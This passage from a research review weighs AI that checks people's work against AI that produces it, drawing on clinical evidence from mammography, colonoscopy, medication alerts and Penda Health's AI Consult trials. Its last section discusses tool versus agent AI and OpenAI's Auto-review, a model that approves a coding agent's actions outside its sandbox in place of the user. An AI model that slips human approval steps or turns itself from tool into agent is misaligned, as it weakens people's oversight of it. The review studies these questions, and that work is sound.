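A British trial with 50 readers had found that such software made no difference on average. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when the software misses a cancer, but the trial had too few such cases. They therefore chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, including 20 cancers where the software had failed to mark the right place. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output and 19 others saw them without it.

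| What the software did with the cancer | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The difference was largest for cancers where the software marked nothing. Six of the 30 cancers may have been impossible to see, but excluding them still left a gap of 33 to 54 percent on the unmarked ones.

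The comparison is weakened because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They ran the second group only after the first group's results surprised them. The readers with the software may simply have been less willing to call patients back. Those readers also did somewhat worse on cancers the software had marked correctly, which would fit this explanation, although that difference could be chance.

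The right-hand column is also evidence that human and machine errors are not independent. These readers never saw the software's output, yet they did worst on the cancers it had missed. People and software may be less likely to miss the same slips, because an author who rereads a sentence tends to see what they meant to write, and a program has no such expectation. Nobody seems to have measured this for intent checks.

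Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by testing the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a current AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent. Their miss rate on these cancers roughly doubled, much as the miss rate did for Galletta's stronger writers.

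Eye-tracking gave some hint of the cause. Readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on the cancers the AI missed, 0.44 compared with 0.47. That change is small beside the large drop in sensitivity, so many readers may have seen the suspicious spot and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Alberdi's team had proposed the same explanation. Looking at less isn't necessarily harmful. HealthManagement's *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which readers with AI looked at less of the breast and were about as accurate.

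All 10 readers worked without AI first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the rounds. In the second round, they made fewer false recalls on the 14 healthy cases where the AI had raised a false prompt, which suggests they had become less inclined to recall anyone. The researchers call the study a pilot and advise interpreting its results with care, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They want AI makers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but without adding prompts that slow readers down.

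The number of cancers missed because of the drop depends on how often the AI misses. If the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, readers miss about three more cancers. The AI would make up for this if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90 by about 3.6 points.

### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have measured compliance most often through drug alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Most of these alerts warn of allergies, interactions or duplicate drugs, so they mainly check for mistakes rather than slips.

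A high override rate can be a reasonable response to poor alerts rather than a sign of carelessness. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that American outpatient clinicians overrode about half of their alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate. The indication alerts prevented one wrong-patient order per 4,000 alerts, so a clinician who dismissed all 4,000 would have been right about the patient 3,999 times. The share of correct alerts that people override is a better measure of carelessness, but a hospital can find it only by having someone review the cases.

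Override rates also don't measure how much people rely on the checker, because there is nothing to override when the checker raises no flag. A department's staff could act on every flag even if they had stopped rereading their work.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Complacency could also persist after people stop using the machine. Some colonoscopy software marks possible polyps on the live video as a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced the software in late 2021, and the date of each examination determined whether it was switched on. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software was introduced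 with those done without it in about the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterward, on days without the software, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

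Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they had to work without AI. Their data also fit another explanation, that the doctors hurried because they were busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, although the difference could be due to chance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned at random.

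A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single center for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and analyzed 4,712 matched patients. In rooms without the software, doctors who started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. The analysis included no beginners, and the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

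If the Polish result is real, a drop in attention seems more likely than deskilling, because three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Neither study can settle what happens to trainees who never learned to search without the software.

### Doctors given faulty answers

Recent randomized trials with language models have mostly tested AI as a producer of answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3 percent on their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since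 only half of the cases had errors, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points.

This is good evidence that a course in AI doesn't protect doctors from a bad answer. It doesn't show whether faulty AI was worse than no AI, because no group worked without it. It is also weak evidence about intent checks, which don't give doctors a diagnosis to adopt.

Another trial comes closer to testing AI as a checker. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and criticized each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 82 percent when they saw the AI's diagnosis second and 85 percent when they saw it first. The difference between 82 and 85 percent could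 easily be due to chance.

When the AI goes second, it is part checker and part producer, since the clinician commits to an answer and then gets both criticism of it and an alternative. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's output, so the trial measures how much a good AI helps rather than how well people are protected against a bad one. When the AI went second, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

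### Commit first, then see the flag

If seeing the machine's output makes people relax or fixate, a designer can withhold it until they have decided for themselves. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes this as the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which participants who used the software to confirm their own search missed fewer cancers than those who got its marks automatically, and raised no more false alarms. The first group missed 21 percent of cancers, while people in a separate experiment who used an interactive version missed 32 percent.

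Everett's clinicians, however, did no better overall by committing first, and on the final diagnosis and next steps they scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI's answer first. That may only mean that the AI was good and deferring to it helped. In a Milan study, radiologists who received deliberately wrong AI recommendations changed their decisions to match in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Committing first evidently doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

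Everett's trial also found that the clinician's view influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had been shown them, but only 3 percent when it had not. An AI that repeats a person's view is a poor check on it, and the agreement may look reassuring. An intent checker has to see the person's work eventually, but it could first work out what the other evidence implies, much as the best omission checkers listed the facts in a transcript before seeing the note.

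### Reasons, warnings and planted errors

Some systems require a person to type a reason before overriding a flag. The closest evidence comes from two hospital checks that asked for specific information. In Adelman's trial, typing a patient's details reduced wrong-patient orders more than a single click did. When Lambert's alerts asked for a diagnosis, clinicians mostly gave an accurate one. Neither study tested a free-text reason, which a hurried doctor can fill with "noted". Requiring a reason can also improve only compliance, since a person who gets no flag has nothing to explain.

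Warning people that the machine makes errors is easy, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier research that instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found, however, that a strongly worded warning reduced over-reliance in two experiments, including one in which cancers were rarer. A mildly worded warning had no effect. These findings do not establish whether a warning still works after someone has read it every day for a year.

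A hospital could also plant known errors, as airport security services do when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. The checker would have to ignore the planted errors, because people learn to trust it when it flags one. The system would then tell the author which planted errors they missed and remove them before the report went out. This would give people the same feedback that made the students with the miss-prone aid watchful. No one appears to have tested this with an intent check.

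Planting errors would show how attentive people are, even if it didn't make them more attentive. If an author catches 40 of 50 planted slips, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A hospital could put its staff's catch rate into the formula to find out whether they had relaxed too far. The planted slips would need to resemble real ones, or the estimate would be wrong.

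Bainbridge recommended periods of unaided work for plant operators, but the practice has a weaker record than one might expect. The Polish doctors spent roughly half of their time without AI, and their detection still seems to have fallen. Okumura's center also split its work about equally between aided and unaided, and saw no decline. Neither study compared doctors who had unaided periods with doctors who had none, so the practice may help without being enough. Its clearest use is to let the hospital compare doctors' unaided results with those from before the machine arrived.

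### Does a quiet checker invite less reliance?

Advocates of checking can reply that much of this evidence concerns machines that produce output for every case. When that output is an answer, a person can accept it without doing any work. An intent checker might flag one radiology report in 50. The radiologist still has to examine every image and dictate every report, so she has less opportunity to become passive.

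*The message matters* tests part of this reply. About 150 people searched mammograms using software that displayed a message instead of marking the image. Some participants saw a message only when the software detected a possible cancer, while others saw either "Recall" or "No Recall" with every image. People missed fewer cancers when the software showed no message for images it classified as normal. Designers should therefore avoid putting a reassuring green tick on every report. But people still relied too much on the software when it flagged only possible cancers, and Alberdi's readers did worst on the cases where the software had marked nothing.

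None of these experiments compares a checker with a producer. Comparing the Pakistani doctors' 14-point loss with the mammogram readers' 32 would be misleading, because the tasks, scores and numbers of machine errors all differed. A fair test would randomly assign people doing the same job to a checker, a producer or neither, give them several months to get used to it, and then make each machine fail without warning. It would compare how many errors reached the finished work. These would be errors people made and no longer caught if the machine was a checker, and would include the machine's own errors if it was a producer.

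## Whether checking improves results, and how it compares with AI that answers

Patients may be no better off even when a checker is accurate and its users stay careful. The best evidence on whether patients benefit comes from two large studies of AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Both compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

### How AI Consult works

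Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The first version of the tool, in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

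The version used in both studies runs automatically. Whenever the clinician moves on from an important field in the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads everything entered so far and returns a green, yellow or red mark, usually within three seconds. Only red interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the alert but can then leave the record unchanged.

Penda first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians lost time waiting to see whether an alert was coming. Adding the tick solved that problem, although the mammogram experiments suggest that people miss more when software labels a case as normal.

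Some of the alerts are close to intent checks. If a record has no vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, the tool turns red, and the clinician probably forgot to take or enter them. Other alerts are about the clinician's judgment. In one of Penda's examples, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic that the clinician had meant to prescribe. Neither study counted the two kinds of alert separately, so their results combine both.

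### Fewer errors in the record

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the others, it ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff of both OpenAI and Penda co-wrote it. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, which began after a month of familiarization, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. They also made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10 percent fewer in ordering tests.

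Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13 percent reduction, this implies that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. The physicians applied a strict standard and often disagreed about it. Pairs who judged the same treatment scored only 0.22 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

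The physicians also saw only the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

The software had little effect on its own. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as clinicians who could not, and the 4 percent reduction in treatment errors could easily have been chance. Penda then arranged for experienced colleagues to coach the clinicians, and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts with a comparison to their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among those who could not. The 13 percent reduction is therefore the combined effect of the checker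 and a management campaign to make clinicians respond to it.

The silent alerts help to explain why clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time. Among the other clinicians, whose records went through the same software, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check stayed between 45 and 50 percent. If the drop had come only from Penda removing needless alerts, the share would have fallen in both groups. The clinicians with the tool evidently learned what triggers the alerts, though this does not necessarily mean they learned to make fewer errors.

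A green result was only weak evidence that care was free of errors. The physicians found a treatment error in 34 percent of the visits that ended on green for treatment, compared with 68 percent of those that ended on red. For the choice of tests, the final color had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings.

Penda also phoned patients eight days later. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer.

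### A trial that counted treatment failures

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

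The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

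Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the result favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were so rare, that ratio means about 23 percent fewer of them with the tool.

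### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

This can happen when the two groups see patients in different places. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups ended up unevenly divided across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

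An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most of its patients are in the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the comparisons.

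The adjusted result deserves more weight here because the tool can't have affected which clinic a patient went to. It is still not evidence of a benefit by the usual standard, since the interval runs from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher odds. In a separate analysis, the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average of them all.

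### Why better notes did not become better outcomes

The notes did improve. Reviewers rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate were about 70 percent higher with the tool. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and rated 92 percent of them definitely (494) or mostly (424) safe and appropriate. It rated 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings do not measure precision, because advice can be safe even if the clinician had made no error.

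Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Much of the possible benefit seems to have been lost because of how clinicians responded to the alerts.

An AI checker can prevent a treatment failure only if a clinician's error would cause the failure, the checker flags the error, and the clinician corrects it. Suppose errors cause half of all failures, the checker flags 60 percent of those errors, and clinicians correct half of the flagged errors. The checker would then prevent 15 percent of failures (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), and a failure rate of 2.0 percent would fall to 1.7 percent.

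The trial was far too small to detect such a change. Its planners chose a sample size that gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. A trial would need about 95,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 1.7 percent, by the standard formula and with the planners' allowance for patients who share a clinician. Advisers to the trial estimated that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalization, would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial.

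Two deaths during the earlier study show how much can depend on what happens after the tool flags a problem. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The tool had logged several red alerts in the background but had not shown them to the clinician. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended giving oxygen. Alerts did not always appear at that early stage, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

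Better care can also make some outcomes look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 7.9 percent of those who received an inappropriate one, apparently because some patients wanted medicine they didn't need. A checker that stops needless antibiotics might therefore leave more patients dissatisfied, although in the trial it barely changed prescribing for fever. Among patients with a temperature of 38 degrees or more, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it.

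Fourteen days is also too short to detect the benefit of finding high blood pressure, which causes harm over years. But clinicians with the tool did not diagnose new cases more often (4.7 percent of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5 percent without it), so there is little sign of a delayed benefit. Penda already had a system of audits and feedback, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary clinic.

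The evidence for the tool is so far better on cost than on health. It cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the main results and left out the other costs of owning the system. They found no serious harm due to the tool. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital across both groups, too few to rule out a rare harm.

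### Breast screening before modern AI

Radiologists have a much longer record with machine checks, because in 1998 the United States approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The software serves as a second reader and doesn't check the radiologist's intent, but the radiologist still makes the decision.

The early software raised far too many false alarms. In the laboratory test reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it averaged 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists caught 42 percent of the cancers, up from 32 percent, but they also called back 24 percent of the healthy women, up from 17 percent.

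Results in clinics were worse. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 222,135 American women screened at 43 sites, seven of which adopted the software. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, according to NEJM Clinician. That is about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies rose by almost 20 percent and the cancer detection rate did not change.

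Others disputed Fenton's 2007 study. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* covers a 2008 study by Gromet, in which a single radiologist using the software found more cancers than one working without it and called back only slightly more women. In 2015, however, another large American study, led by Constance Lehman, also found no improvement in accuracy.

### A second look at mammograms marked normal

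A newer German system raises far fewer flags, and only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at 12 screening sites in a study called PRAIM. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds it suspicious, a group discusses the case. If a radiologist marks an examination as normal but the AI classifies it as suspicious with high confidence, a feature called the safety net shows an alert with the suspicious area outlined. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

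| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had marked the examination normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

An alert appeared about once in 117 examinations, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. That 9 percent precision is acceptable because a correct alert may save a life and a false one usually takes a minute or two to read, though it would be far too low for a spelling checker. The radiologists also filtered the alerts well. Of the women they called back after accepting an alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all the women called back in the AI group.

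Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a slight overstatement, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of these women independently. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, but follow-up over two to three years should show which of the women with rejected alerts developed cancer.

Overall, the sites found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They called back about the same share of women either way. The increase can't be attributed to the safety net alone, because the software also tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. The study was also not randomized, so radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for the examinations tagged normal and then switched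 to other software for the harder ones. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and several checks supported the correction, but a randomized trial would have avoided the problem.

Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily save more lives. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The detection rate counts finding such a growth as a success even if it would never have harmed the woman and she is treated for it unnecessarily.

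The strongest evidence on what happens to women afterward comes from a Swedish trial in which AI had a larger role. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read each examination, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These results show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but they don't show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced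 radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

A safety net can't reduce that work, because the radiologist has to read every examination first. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if the AI had closed every examination it tagged as normal without a radiologist looking, reading would have fallen by 57 percent and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. This supports having AI do the routine work, but cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologists will appear only in the follow-up.

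*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system in Britain. In a simulation on past cases, replacing the second of two readers with the AI raised detection by 17.7 percent and cut reading time by 32 percent. When the researchers ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found that its thresholds needed recalibrating. The British gain is almost identical to the German one, but it comes from a simulation rather than clinical use, so comparing the two can't show whether AI is more useful as a safety net or as a reader.

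### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Experiments that vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own come closer to a direct comparison. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 3 points higher than those who gave their own first. The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for either order. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first also averaged 631 seconds per case, against 688 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance too.

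The AI alone averaged 87 percent. Neither group of doctors beat it, so the doctors added nothing measurable to the AI's answers on these written cases. But the cases included the history, examination and test results, which a real doctor has to obtain. The AI helped most by preventing very poor answers, as a safety net should.

How the AI took part mattered more than the order. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who had an ordinary version of GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, although the AI alone had a median score of 92 percent. Everett's team credits the gain in its own trial to having the AI compare and criticize the two analyses, but the participants in that trial also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier one.

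An essay in TIME describes a Duke University test of software that looks for swelling and small bleeds in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. Experts found more of these with the software, but it also mistook harmless blurs for damage. The Duke team advised radiologists to read the scan carefully first and then consult the software. The essay doesn't mention any comparison between this order and consulting the software first.

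### People with AI compared with AI alone

Broader research compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

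People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who do barely better than guessing, as with the hotel reviews, can't tell which of its answers to reject.

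*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers newer systems. It draws on 420 papers about generative AI, which AI agents found and read while people checked small samples of the agents' work. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high.

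These results are often a fair objection to having a person approve an AI's decisions, but a weaker one to using AI as a checker. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the first analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results, this could be chance. The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as something to test in future experiments, because those studies differ from the others in many ways.

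An intent check is a division of labor, but this research mostly doesn't cover it. The first analysis included only experiments that reported how well the AI did the task alone. A program that has only the text of a radiology report can't read the X-ray, so it has no such score. If results depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, there is still some reason for optimism about slips. A radiologist can tell better than any machine whether she meant "left", so she should be good at deciding which flags to accept. A clinical officer who gets a red alert about a diagnosis may be less able than the model to judge it, which could be why Penda's panel disagreed with so many of the responses.

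### Where the direct comparison is missing

No published study appears to have compared the finished work of people using an AI checker with that of people using an AI producer for the same job. Both Penda studies compared a checker with no AI. PRAIM combined a safety net with tags that radiologists saw before reading, and MASAI combined sorting with marks on the image. In Everett's trial, both groups of doctors received a full diagnosis from the AI, so even the doctors who answered first had more than a checker.

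Direct comparisons between AI that checks and AI that answers are most lacking for intent checks. Researchers have tested AI proofreading and AI drafting of radiology reports, but in separate studies with different radiologists and different definitions of an error. In code review, the published counts of bugs found don't show whether a programmer with an AI reviewer ships better code than an AI agent with a human reviewer. The comparison of benefit checks simulated three methods of checking and none in which AI produces the answer.

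Penda could run the missing trial comparing AI that checks with AI that answers. It would need little new software, since the model that raises the alerts could also draft a diagnosis and plan for another group of clinicians. Treatment failures are too rare to show a difference between the groups, so the trial would need to count errors. Physicians would also need to examine some of the patients in person, because a model that drafts the notes could make them look good even when the care was poor.

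## Whether the checking role is a safer path to more capable AI

The model behind Penda's alerts could also draft the diagnosis, and most strong models that people use as checkers could also produce the work they check. Calling checking the safer path for such models may mean that a strong model does less harm if it only checks people's work. It may also mean that a company that sets out to build checkers will reach stronger models more safely than one that builds producers. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

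### What a flag can't do

The simplest argument for the first claim is that a checker has little power to act. A program that can only display "Which did you mean?" can't sell shares or prescribe a drug, whatever goes wrong inside it.

Karnofsky (2012) made a broader version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticized an institute that hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that people could live with. He proposed instead building AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. What he called a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then displays the calculation while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can build AI that only calculates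 and displays.

Google Maps is still a producer, because it supplies the route. A checker would be more limited, flagging the driver's chosen route only if it led somewhere other than the address in her calendar. Even so, flags influence people. In Galletta's study, students made correct sentences worse because Word had flagged them.

Another argument for the checking role is that a person remains the author. If a report turns out to be wrong, the hospital can ask the radiologist what she meant, much as Adelman's team phoned clinicians about cancelled orders. The hospital could not do this for a sentence that an AI producer made up. But this protection weakens if the radiologist stops rereading her reports and signs whatever the checker passes.

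The last argument is that a checker builds a record. People accept or dismiss each flag, so a hospital can measure how far to trust the checker before giving it more power, such as a hard stop. The record has to be long, because even after 300 flags of one kind with no false alarms, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent. An event with a 1 percent chance has about a 5 percent chance of never happening in 300 tries. The record also leaves out the errors the checker missed.

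### The pull from tool to agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, the essayist Gwern argues that people will not leave out the second step for long, because agents are worth more. Waiting for a person limits a system's speed. If human approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the pace. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, since a system that can choose what data to collect, or how long to work on a problem, learns more than one that can't. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering.

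His most relevant example is chess played by people with computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the program was playing most of the game, and the person picked among its suggestions. Around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. The person's job has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. As the program improved, it went from checking moves to producing them, without anyone deciding that it should.

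In chess, only the result of the game matters, so once programs played better than people, a human choice could do little but harm. An intent check, however, is judged by what the person meant, and a stronger program does not automatically know that better than the person does. People therefore have a lasting role wherever their intention matters for its own sake, as with a payment or a vote, but less of one where customers only want the result. Gwern points out that a driver wants to arrive, and directions are a substitute for that.

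Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't use the institute's safety theories either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That may be right about a reckless few, but it doesn't cover the more ordinary case of careful companies adding autonomy a little at a time because waiting for people is expensive. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the step from tool to agent look even smaller, because anyone with a tool can ask it for the best action and have a short program carry out the answer, repeatedly.

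Karnofsky expected tools to remain the default because nearly all software at the time worked that way. Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's view that tools tend to be turned into agents, and two systems from 2026 show how this happens.

### A second model in the user's place

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, is the second model that answers Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with a snapshot from inside OpenAI:

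| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions by Codex | 10,000 |
| Outside the sandbox, so reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Users would otherwise have faced 720 requests instead of 3, which fits the roughly 200-fold drop in stops for human approval.

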